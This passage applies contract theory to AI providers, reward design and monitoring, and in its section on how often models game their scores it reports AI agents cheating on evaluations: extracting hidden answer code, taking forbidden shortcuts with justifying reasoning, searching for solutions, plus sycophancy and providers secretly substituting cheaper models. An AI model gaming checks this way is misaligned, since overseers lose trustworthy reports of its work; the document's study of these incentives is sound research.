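If τ is 0.04, for example, the client should offer 20 percent. Quality then reaches 80 percent of its maximum, and the client keeps 64 percent of M. Carroll's worst-case share, √(c/y), has the same form because his principal's guarantee can also be written as (1 − b) × y(1 − τ/b), with τ = c/y. The formulas arise for different reasons, since Sreenivas and Larson's client knows everything the provider can do and does not have to guard against a worst case.

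As before, the best share would be 1 if the provider were willing to pay a fee in advance.

Now suppose the provider can choose between two models. Its profit from either one is

M[b − τ − τ ln(b/τ)].

The better model has a higher M and costs more per token. If its τ is still lower, the provider always uses it. If its τ is higher, the provider uses the weaker model at low shares and switches to the better one at the share where both models give it the same profit, if that share is below 1.

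Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they paired Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and assumed the larger one cost four times as much per token. Both models needed well over 100 tokens before they got any answers right. These "burn-in" tokens add a fixed cost that is higher for the larger model, which delays the switch. The predicted switching share is 0.367, but the same curves would give about 0.22 without the burn-in cost.

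The table shows the effect on the client, calculated from the fitted curves. The client values each percentage point of accuracy at 1.

| Provider's share | Model it uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1B | 512 | 43 | 37 |
| 0.23 | 1B | 606 | 46 | 35 |
| 0.36 | 1B | 691 | 47 | 30 |
| 0.37 | 3B | 594 | 71 | 44 |
| 0.50 | 3B | 657 | 74 | 37 |

The single-model formula gives a share of 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, but at 0.23 the provider still uses the smaller model. To get the larger model, the client has to raise the share to the point where the provider switches, and an offer just below that point is worse for the client than 0.14. In the standard linear model, a slightly higher share always produces slightly more effort, whereas here most of the improvement comes at once, when the provider changes models.

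Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning program play the provider. In each round, it was given a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token limits, and received its profit on 16 questions as feedback. After 2,000 rounds, it had learned to switch to the larger Llama model at a share of 0.409, compared with the predicted 0.367. For other pairs of models, the learned and predicted shares were typically within 10 to 15 percent of each other. They attribute the differences to the limited choice of token limits and to noise.

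The setup made this agreement more likely, because the larger model's price was usually set so that a switching share would exist, and the program was given the mathematical terms that appear in the profit formula. When three larger language models played the provider and saw only prices and recent results, they also favoured the better model at higher shares, but they spent fewer tokens than was optimal.

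### Clients who can leave

Clients can usually cancel a subscription or stop sending requests whenever they like. A client's exit rule is the rule it uses to decide when to end a service. Velasevic and colleagues found that an exit rule can make an otherwise good contract reward the worse model.

Suppose a client needs one difficult software fault repaired, pays for a successful repair, and then leaves. The provider needs 1/0.61 = 1.64 tries on average with the better of the two Claude models, and 1/0.50 = 2 with the worse one.

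| | Success rate | Cost per try | Average number of tries | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.61 | $27.03 | 1.64 | $44.3 |
| Worse model | 0.50 | $8.05 | 2 | $16.1 |

The provider receives one payment in either case, so it earns $28.2 more with the worse model. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both profits. The worse model is more profitable whenever the ratio of success rates (here 1.22) is smaller than the ratio of costs (3.36).

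This outcome isn't necessarily bad for the client, which gets its repair for the same payment after an average of 0.36 more failed tries. The better model is worth its extra cost only if each failed try costs the client more than about $78, for example through delay or damage. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client wants the better model.

All-or-nothing pay gives the provider a large bonus only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, it is the contract with the lowest average pay for a provider that doesn't mind risk. It is an extreme version of the bonus for winning two bids, which also cost less than a commission. But if the client leaves after the first failure, every completed contract contains a failure, and the provider never gets the bonus. The provider would lose $69.3 on average with the better model and $16.1 with the worse one, so if it expected this, it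 would use the worse model or refuse the job.

Limiting the number of tasks doesn't solve the problem. In one of Velasevic and colleagues' examples, the contract covers at most two tasks. The better model succeeds three quarters of the time and costs $1 per task, while the worse one succeeds a quarter of the time and costs nothing. The provider receives $2 for one success out of one, $4 for two out of two, and nothing otherwise. These payments are enough to make the provider use the better model if the client always stays for one task or always stays for two. But if the client leaves after a success on the first task, the provider earns an average of 25 cents after costs with the better model and 50 cents with the worse one.

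A client's threat to leave can also improve quality. Suppose the client pays a flat fee per task and leaves after the first failure. The better Claude model would keep the client for 2.56 tasks on average, and the worse one for 2. At a fee of $100 per task, the provider earns $187 with the better model and $184 with the worse one, so it prefers the better model even though no payment depends on success. At $50, the worse model is more profitable because the profit on each task is too small to make keeping the client longer worthwhile.

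### A bonus that works for any exit rule

The provider may not know the client's exit rule, so Velasevic and colleagues looked for a contract that makes the better model at least as profitable as the worse one under every exit rule the client might use. Among such contracts, they wanted the one with the lowest maximum payment.

The contract uses the likelihood ratio from the one-period case. Let L be the probability of the whole record of results under the worse model, divided by its probability under the better one. When the client leaves, it pays the provider a fixed bonus B if L is at most 1, meaning that the record is at least as likely under the better model, and nothing otherwise.

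For the two Claude models, a record with s successes and f failures gives

L = (0.50/0.61)^s × (0.50/0.39)^f.

Each success multiplies L by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. The provider therefore gets the bonus if at least 55.5 percent of the tasks succeed, which is about halfway between the two success rates.

The bonus has to cover the extra cost of the better model. For any one exit rule, the smallest sufficient bonus is

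(extra cost of the better model)/(difference in the chance of earning the bonus).

| When the client leaves | Results that earn the bonus | Chance with the better and worse models | Extra cost | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | A success | 61% and 50% | $19.0 | $173 |
| After the first success | A success on the first try | 61% and 50% | $28.2 | $256 |
| After the first failure | At least two successes first | 37% and 25% | $53.2 | $436 |

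The client must offer enough for the most demanding exit rule it might use. Velasevic and colleagues find that rule by working backwards from the last possible task. When each result is either a pass or a fail, a computer can do this quickly because only the numbers of successes and failures matter.

The bonus also has to grow with the maximum length of the contract. Over 100 tasks, the better model costs an extra $1,898, so the bonus must be at least that large even if the results identify the model almost perfectly. If the contract could go on indefinitely, no finite bonus would be enough.

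After 100 tasks, an honest provider would still miss the bonus about 13 percent of the time through bad luck. The client can be more lenient, for instance by paying whenever L is at most 20. An honest provider would then miss the bonus at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the exit rule, but the bonus would have to be larger because a provider using the worse model would also get it more often.

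A client that doesn't know the worse model's success rate can use an approximate score. The score starts at 1, and after each task the client multiplies it by

1 + λ(0.61 − result),

where 0.61 is the promised success rate, the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ determines how strongly each result counts. Setting λ to 0.46 reproduces L exactly in this example, and nearby values work almost as well. But to work out how large the bonus should be, the client still needs to know the costs and success rates of both models.

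### Why the contract is not linear

When results are either pass or fail, Velasevic and colleagues' contract, like Holmström and Milgrom's, depends only on running totals. But it pays a single bonus based on those totals instead of paying for each success, because the two models make very different assumptions.

| | Holmström and Milgrom | Velasevic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's attitude to risk | Constant absolute risk aversion | Indifferent |
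| Lowest possible pay | No limit | Zero |
| Length of the job | Fixed | The client can leave after any task |
| Agent's choices | New effort in every period | One of two policies for choosing models |
| Principal's aim | Highest average profit | Lowest maximum payment that secures the better model |

The restriction to two policies matters most for the bonus. Suppose the contract covers at most nine tasks and the first five succeed. Even if the other four all failed, L would still be just below 1, so the provider has already secured the bonus. It can save $76 by using the cheaper model for the remaining tasks, much as the representative stops working once she has met her quota. The contract deters the provider from using the cheaper model throughout, but not from switching to it after these early successes.

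Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that the contract deters only some of the alternatives. In one of their examples, it fails to deter some options that are both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed to deter. With real data, however, a contract designed to get the provider to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard.

Simple pay per success fails when the client leaves after a success because pay has a floor. At $173 per success, each try is worth $78 to the provider after its costs. The provider therefore wants the job to continue, and using the worse model makes it last longer. In the 1987 contract, each period's pay only compensates the agent for her effort and risk, so she gains nothing by prolonging the job.

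A provider willing to pay for its failures could accept a contract of the 1987 kind. Suppose it receives $98 for each success and pays the client $83 for each failure. It then earns an average of 38 cents per task with the better model and loses 55 cents with the worse one. The better model is more profitable whether the client leaves after a success, a failure or a fixed number of tasks. The provider also can't gain by switching to the worse model after a good start, because it still pays $83 for every later failure. The client pays about $27 per task on average, instead of $105 when pay can't be negative.

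Few providers would agree to such terms unless both sides could verify each result, which may be costly. A client could also send unusually hard tasks to collect the penalties, so the contract would have to specify which kinds of task it covers. The client would also need enough bargaining power to propose such a contract. As Artola Velasco and colleagues point out, providers of language models now set the pricing rule, which leaves users with little leverage.

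## Training rewards as contracts with a learning system

A provider that trains its own model has to decide what to reward. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores a very large number of attempts and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. An attempt may be a single answer or a series of steps, such as reading a tender, looking up prices and writing a bid.

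### Reward and pay

The sum of the rewards over all the steps of an attempt is called the return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write its average as

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the average number of times the model does so. (Many developers also discount later steps, so that they count for less.) Without discounting, this has the same form as the 1987 contract, which pays a fixed amount for each kind of event times the number of such events.

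The two sums are linear for different reasons. Holmström and Milgrom let the principal choose any pay rule and proved that a linear one was best. In reinforcement learning, the sum is part of how researchers define the problem, so its linearity is not evidence that it gives good incentives.

Training also works differently from an offer. A sales representative can read a new commission plan, work out what it rewards and change her behaviour the same day. A training algorithm changes the model's tendencies gradually, and can only reinforce behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If the model never checks a delivery date, it never earns the reward for checking one. But a model keeps its habits after training ends, whereas the representative would stop making extra visits if her commission ended.

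### Why the best reward can exaggerate

Developers commonly build a penalty into the score for moving too far from the starting model, because a model that moves too far may produce incoherent text that still scores well. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this penalty to treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The leader chooses the reward. The follower is the model, which responds by maximising

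average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because of the penalty, doubling every reward changes the model's behaviour, much as a higher commission rate changes a salesperson's effort.

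Suppose the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

| Reward for slanted answer | Reward for neutral answer | Chance of neutral answer | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

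The second row rewards each answer by exactly what it is worth to the user. The third row exaggerates the differences in worth between answers, which serves the user better because it overcomes more of the starting model's tendencies. An unlimited reward would push the model too far, so Wang, Lin and colleagues cap the reward at B, a limit they compare to limited liability in a contract.

They then prove that the best reward has only two levels. Responses worth more than the average value the user ends up with should get the maximum, B, and responses worth less should get nothing. Raising the reward for one response slightly makes that response more likely and all the others proportionally less likely, so the user gains if the response is worth more than the current average and loses if it is worth less. Any reward between zero and B can therefore be improved by raising it for an above-average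 response or lowering it for a below-average one.

For example, suppose a model writes poor, fair and good bids with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. These bids are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the manufacturer, and β is again 1. If B is 1, the best rule rewards fair and good bids equally, for an average value of 0.88. If B is 3, the best rule rewards only good bids, for an average value of 1.52. The stronger reward makes good bids common enough that a fair bid is worth less than the average.

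This theory assumes that the leader can measure what each response is worth. Under the rule it produces, a tiny difference in value can move a response from no reward to the full reward, so Wang, Lin and colleagues used a smoother version in their experiments. They steered already trained models during text generation, without retraining them. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as those of the usual methods in about 67 percent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the new reward did better.

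### Rewarding steps or results

A developer can reward each step of a task or only its result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for mathematics and programming in which a checker tests only the final answer. Under this method, a model that guesses the right answer and makes up its reasoning gets the same score as one that solves the problem.

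Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 theorem may seem to support giving a reward only at the end of an attempt. In their model, the principal pays once, after the last period, and the payment doesn't depend on the order of events. Without discounting, a developer can likewise add up the rewards for ten steps and give the total at the end. Every possible attempt then has the same return as before, so the same behaviour is still best.

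But that total still counts what happened at each step. A pass or fail for the finished bid contains much less information, and the theorem doesn't show that it is enough to set the reward. The theorem also assumes that each result depends only on the effort in its own period. This is reasonable for ten separate bids but not for ten steps of the same bid, because misreading the tender spoils the later steps. The theorem therefore supports scoring separate tasks and adding up the scores, but it doesn't show how to reward the steps within a task.

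Step rewards can make learning faster. The agent in the 1987 model already knows how her effort affects the results, so if she is paid on commission, it makes no difference whether she receives ten payments or their sum. A training algorithm has to estimate this effect from noisy scores. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The score for one step has a variance of 0.09, and the total score has a variance of 0.9. An algorithm that receives only the total therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to measure the effect of a change in one step equally well.

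Step rewards also give the developer more chances to make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled, collecting bonus items, instead of following the course. The reward for each item was supposed to encourage progress, but collecting more items was easier than racing.

The informativeness principle favours checking a model's steps when they show something that the result does not, such as invented reasoning. But the model can also game this check, for instance by writing reasoning that only looks careful.

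### What the score leaves out

Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the reward but lower the outcome's value to the developer. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If only the attic earns a reward, the robot scores more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the two clean rooms twice as much.

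Rewarding the attic and the bedroom solves this problem only if the robot never acts at random. In that case, it can't score more by cleaning fewer rooms, because each rewarded room is worth as much as the unrewarded one. But a robot that can act at random might clean only the attic, and only half the time. Its average reward and the average value to the owner are then both 0.5. If it instead always cleans only the kitchen, it gets no reward but produces a value of 1, so the worse behaviour again gets the higher reward.

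They proved that this holds generally. If a model can choose any mixture of behaviours, every reward is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the developer would, it is the same for all behaviour, or the developer values all behaviour equally. This is because the average reward and the average value are both linear in the same counts. If neither is constant, either they always rise and fall together or some change in the counts raises one and lowers the other.

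The definition is strict because a single possible reversal makes a reward hackable, even if training would never lead the model there. Alexander Pan and colleagues tested what happens in training by deliberately giving models imperfect rewards in nine settings. Reward hacking occurred in five of them, according to Skalse and colleagues.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, try to predict which kinds of quality a model will neglect. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's model of work with several parts. The work has N kinds of quality, the evaluation covers K of them, and the model has a limited amount of effort to divide among all N. Let w_i be the value of quality i to the developer and r_i its weight in the score. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the model follows the score instead of the developer's real aims. The model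 then behaves as if quality i had the weight

- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it;
- (1 − λ)w_i if it does not.

Wang and Huang divide this weight by w_i to get a distortion index, D_i. It equals λr_i/w_i + 1 − λ for a covered quality and 1 − λ for an uncovered one. The uncovered qualities always have the lowest index, so they get less effort than they should.

Suppose the clarity of a bid and the suitability of the pump are equally valuable, and each rises with the square root of the effort put into it. The best split of effort is then half and half, but the score covers only clarity, with r_i equal to w_i.

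| λ | Index for clarity | Index for suitability | Share of effort on suitability | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26% |

A developer could estimate the index before releasing a model, because a learned reward model is a program and the developer can calculate how its score responds to each kind of quality. An employer usually can't do this with a manager's judgment. People would still have to supply the values w_i, and the developer would have to estimate λ by comparing how the model behaves with and without evaluation. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. If raters can't easily distinguish a pleasing answer from a correct one, the score gives too much weight to pleasing the user.

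They also wrongly claim that a covered quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the score gives clarity only half its true weight. Clarity's index falls to 0.6, but suitability's is only 0.2, so clarity still gets 90 percent of the effort. A developer should therefore compare the indexes with one another instead of with 1.

### Whether more tools mean less coverage

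Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that evaluation covers less and less of the work as a model gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one kind of quality, which is whether the model uses the tool correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the model correctly transfers a price from a web page to a spreadsheet. With T tools, and a fraction α of the pairs interacting, the number of kinds of quality is at least

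N = T + αT(T − 1)/2.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of pairs it covers falls towards zero. The table assumes that half of all pairs interact and that the developer can run three checks for each tool.

| Tools | Kinds of quality | Checks | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 30 | 92% |
| 20 | 115 | 60 | 52% |
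| 50 | 662.5 | 150 | 23% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 300 | 12% |

Wang and Huang present their assumptions as axioms that no alignment researcher could deny. Several are hard to dispute, such as that work has more than one kind of quality and that computing is limited. But their axiom about coverage requires only that the evaluation report fewer numbers than there are kinds of quality. A single score equal to the total value of the work, Σ w_i q_i, where q_i is the level of quality i and w_i is its weight, satisfies this axiom, yet a model that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the developer wants. The model neglects some kinds of quality only because Wang and Huang later assume that each number in the evaluation covers one kind and that the remaining kinds affect none of the numbers.

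They anticipate the objection that one check of the final result could cover everything, and reply that a single score lets the model improve in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. But the developer's objective in their formal model is also a single sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. In Baker's terms, the score's alignment with the objective matters, not how many numbers it contains. The manufacturer's profit on an order, for example, reflects the price, the delivery date, the choice of pump and many interactions between them, without a separate check for each.

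A check of the final result covers whatever affects that result, but it misses effects that appear later or elsewhere. For example, code can pass the check and still be hard to maintain. Adding tools therefore reduces coverage only if their interactions matter in ways that the check misses. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an agent neglects an uncovered quality less severely when effort on a covered one also improves it.

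They suggest testing this directly by giving the same model more tools and measuring the kinds of quality that the evaluation ignores. They leave this test to future work, so their claim about tools remains a prediction. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable model would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing the work better.

### How often models game their scores

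Recent tests leave little doubt that current models sometimes game their scores. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. It counted as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.)

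METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three estimates from the same evaluation.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
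| As success | Over 270 hours |

The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Part of the problem is that only five of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so the test can't measure long horizons reliably. Still, the estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether cheating counts as success. A training algorithm whose checker can't detect cheating counts it as success, as in the last row, and reinforces it along with the honest work.

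Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so substantially more often. The difference suggests that this training contributed, though the comparison involves only one pair of models. In 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

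Some models that almost never took shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the same pattern with 20 hard programming problems from large public projects. Gui ran each model three times on each problem, in an environment that contained no copy of the solution. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems.

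The effort that gaming takes compared with real work explains this pattern well. This was q in the example of the manufacturer's bid checker, where a low q meant more gaming. Real work takes a lot of effort on a hard problem, so q is low even if the shortcut is no easier than before.

Gui believes that the models learned to search for solutions because some of their training environments had accidentally contained them. This is plausible, but the experiment examined the models only after training. Gui also chose problems that were likely to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. Some of what Gui counts as cheating, such as looking through installed software packages, can be normal troubleshooting when a problem involves linking to a software library or a package dependency, as two of these did.

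Reward hacking is hard to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the common practice of having a language model read a record of an attempt and decide whether it involved hacking. Such a judge can mistake honest work for hacking or miss a well-disguised shortcut. According to METR, the wording of the instructions probably affects how often a model cheats, so rates from different tests are hard to compare.

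### An agent that learns from past pay

The agent in the 1987 model understands her contract and plans ahead. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that instead chooses actions based on their past rewards. This agent could be a new employee who is unsure what the job requires, or an AI provider whose software chooses a model for each task based on past profits, like the learning program in Sreenivas and Larson's experiment.

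The analysis focuses on mean-based learners, which track how much each action would have earned so far and rarely take one that would have earned clearly less than another. The principal knows the agent learns this way and can change the contract from round to round, but can't make the agent pay.

Their example has three actions and a success worth 1 to the principal.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
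|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the principal offers the same payment for success in every round. A payment of 1/3 is just enough to induce moderate effort and leaves the principal (1 − 1/3) × 1/2 = 1/3 per round. A payment of 2/3 is just enough to induce full effort and also leaves 1/3. No fixed contract does better, so the principal can earn at most 400 over 1,200 rounds with one.

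The principal earns more with a free-fall contract, which offers one contract for a while and then pays nothing for the rest of the job. In this example, the payment is just over 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and zero for the last 600. The table shows what the learner would have earned by taking each action from the start.

| After round | No effort | Moderate effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
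| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

For the first 600 rounds, full effort is slightly ahead, so the learner works hard and the principal earns 200. When the payments stop, full effort quickly falls behind, but moderate effort still has a better record than no effort. The learner therefore continues with moderate effort for 600 rounds without pay, which earns the principal another 300, for a total of 500. Over those unpaid rounds, the learner loses the 100 it gained in the first half.

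A representative who understood the new terms would stop working immediately. This is why a constant contract can be best for an agent who plans ahead but not for one who learns from past results. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that when each task either succeeds or fails, some free-fall contract is the best contract against a mean-based learner. This also holds when tasks have more than two possible results, if the principal uses only linear contracts. If the principal can change the relative pay for different results during the job, more complicated contracts may do better.

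A free-fall contract can leave both the principal and the learning agent better off than the best fixed contract, because the temporary high payment makes the agent work harder than the principal would otherwise find worthwhile. In the example, the combined gain is 500, compared with 400 under a fixed payment of 1/3, although the principal gets all of the 500.

No changing contract beats the best fixed one against a more sophisticated type of learner, the no-swap-regret learner. This learner looks separately at the rounds in which it took each action and checks whether another action would have done better in those rounds. In the example, the mean-based learner ends with zero overall, and no single action would have earned it more over the whole job. But its 600 rounds of unpaid moderate effort cost it 100, and it would have lost nothing by making no effort in them. A no-swap-regret learner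 would detect this loss and stop making the unpaid effort.

The principal also needs to know how long the job will last. If the job ended after 600 rounds, the principal would never get the unpaid work. If it went on well beyond 1,200 rounds, the learner would make no effort in the extra rounds, because moderate effort would have fallen behind too. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage over a fixed contract shrinks sharply as the job's length becomes less certain.

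A language model that has finished training differs from both kinds of learner because it doesn't reduce its effort when the rewards stop. Any shortcuts that training reinforced also remain until somebody detects them and retrains the model.

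## Monitoring: what it is worth and what it costs

A developer can't train a shortcut out of a model until somebody notices it, and noticing takes time and money. So does catching a careless sales representative or a provider that runs a cheaper model than it promised. The examples so far have mostly treated the noise in the performance measure as fixed, but a principal can often reduce it by checking more frequently or more carefully, and has to decide how much checking is worth paying for.

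### The value of precision

In the continuous model, the combined surplus under a contract with slope b is

b/c − b²/(2c) − (r/2)σ²b².

A small cut in σ² from better measurement is worth (r/2)b² per unit of variance removed. If the principal keeps the same slope, the cost of risk falls by this amount and the first two terms don't change. The principal would also want to raise the slope a little, but this adds almost nothing, because b already maximized surplus and a small change in slope near the maximum has a negligible effect.

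With r = 2, this comes to 0.69 per unit when the slope is 0.83 and 0.04 when the slope is 0.2. Under a flat wage it is zero, because pay doesn't depend on the measure. The principal should therefore measure most carefully where incentives are strongest, which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the monitoring intensity principle in their 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*. Better measurement also justifies stronger incentives, so the principal has to choose the two together.

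Suppose the manufacturer can take several independent readings of the representative's work and average them. Each reading has a noise variance of 0.5, r is 2 and c is 1.

| Readings | Noise variance | Best slope | Surplus before the cost of readings | Gain from the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
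| 4 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.025 |

If each reading costs 0.03, the manufacturer should take three. But if it had to keep the slope at 0.2 to protect some unmeasured task, it should take only one, because a second reading would gain it only 0.01.

If the provider doesn't mind risk, r is zero and precision has no value in the formula. But when pay can't be negative, the client still has to overpay if the test is imprecise. In the software-repair example with two Claude models, the client paid $105 per task on average to secure the better model, because the worse one also succeeded half the time. Suppose a closer review would approve 80 percent of the better model's work and 40 percent of the worse model's. The client would then have to pay $18.98/0.4 = $47.45 for each approval, or $38 per task on average. It could therefore spend up to $67 per task on the review without losing money.

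### Random checks

A principal who can't afford to check every job can check some at random. Suppose the provider saves g by doing careless work and loses F if a check reveals it. If the manufacturer checks with probability p, careless work doesn't pay as long as pF is at least g, so the manufacturer needs

p ≥ g/F.

With a gain of $20 and a penalty of $100, it has to check one bid in five. With a penalty of $1,000, one in fifty would be enough.

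This reasoning leads back to Mirrlees's rare, enormous penalties, which limited liability again rules out. Often the most a provider can lose is its pay for the job, so the manufacturer can raise the penalty only by raising the pay.

Suppose a careful bid costs the provider $30, a careless one costs $10, and a check costs the manufacturer $125. If the manufacturer pays W and withholds all of it when it finds careless work, it has to check with probability at least 20/W for the provider to prefer careful work.

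| Pay per bid | Share of bids checked | Average cost of checks | Total cost per bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 67% | $83 | $113 |
| $50 | 40% | $50 | $100 |
| $100 | 20% | $25 | $125 |

The cheapest combination of pay and checks pays the provider $20 more than its costs. In general, the best pay is the square root of the product of g and the cost of a check, as long as this covers the provider's costs. So when checks cost more, the best contract has higher pay and fewer checks.

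Errors in real checks weaken the deterrent. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged 78 percent of substitutions and 8 percent of honest changes in settings, so cheating raised the chance of an accusation by only 70 percentage points. With a $20 gain from cheating and a $100 penalty, the manufacturer would have to use such an audit on 29 percent of jobs, instead of the 20 percent needed with an error-free audit. An honest provider that had changed its settings would pay the penalty on about 2 percent of its jobs.

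The manufacturer also has to keep its promise to check. At the cheapest combination, a $125 check can recover at most $50, so once a bid has arrived the manufacturer would rather skip the check. A provider that expects this will be careless. The manufacturer could commit to checking by hiring an outside auditor to pick bids at random for checking.

More information can do harm if only the principal sees it. Zhu (2019) found that better private monitoring can significantly reduce productivity when the new information strongly affects incentives but is weak evidence of what the worker did, because the principal can abuse the information. Checking less often can lead to better results in such cases, which Zhu takes as an argument for some privacy at work.

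### A closer look after a bad result

The manufacturer can use the result of a bid to decide whether to check it. Suppose that careful bids fail 20 percent of the time and careless ones 60 percent, and the manufacturer checks only failed bids. If the provider gains $20 from a careless bid and pays a $100 penalty when caught, the manufacturer must check at least 20 percent of careless bids to deter carelessness. It can do this by checking a third of failed bids, because a third of 60 percent is 20 percent.

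A careful provider fails much less often, so the manufacturer checks only 6.7 percent of its bids. This cuts the average cost of checks from $25 to $8.33 per bid without weakening the deterrent.

If a contract pays only for success, the principal may do better to check apparent successes before paying for them than to check failures. A provider that fails already gets nothing, so the principal has no pay left to withhold after a failure.

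A principal can also decide after each check whether to buy another. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes found that under certain conditions the principal should stop when the evidence crosses an upper or a lower threshold. The best pay is then a base wage plus a single fixed bonus. Once the evidence points strongly one way, another check is unlikely to change whether the agent gets the bonus, so it is not worth buying.

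### Second opinions on AI work

*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) applies this idea to a client that buys code from an AI provider. The client can check almost for free whether the code compiles, and can then pay an expert to read it. The contract specifies in advance which results of the first check lead to an expert review and what the provider receives in each case.

The cost of a review can use up the whole gain from the work. In one of the paper's examples, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The first result provides no information, and a review that reveals the truth costs 1. Using the good model would create a gain of 1, but to secure that gain the client must pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the review, which leaves the client with nothing. In the standard model without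 reviews, a linear contract always leaves the client some share of the gain.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops the model further and tests it on data. Deciding which first results to review can be hard, because with 20 possible first grades there are more than a million combinations of grades to review. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can come close to the best contract in every case. But if the provider chooses among only a few models, the client never needs to review more grades than there are models, which makes the search manageable.

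In the question-answering experiment, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The client could see for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For 30 cents, it could have the answer compared with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the client.

Under the best contract, the client reviews only short answers. The client pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and 3 cents for any long answer. Only 11 percent of GPT-4o's answers are short, so reviews cost about 3 cents per answer on average. The client keeps $1.00 per question, 14 percent more than under the best contract where it reviews every answer or none.

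The gain comes from getting a better model cheaply. An answer from GPT-4o is worth $1.08 on average, and one from GPT-4o mini is worth 88 cents. Paying by length alone can't make the provider choose GPT-4o, because GPT-3.5 Turbo writes more short answers and GPT-4o mini writes slightly more long ones. A client that never reviews answers therefore has to settle for GPT-4o mini, while one that always reviews them spends 30 cents to gain 20. The adaptive contract gains the same 20 cents for about 8 cents, including the provider's pay.

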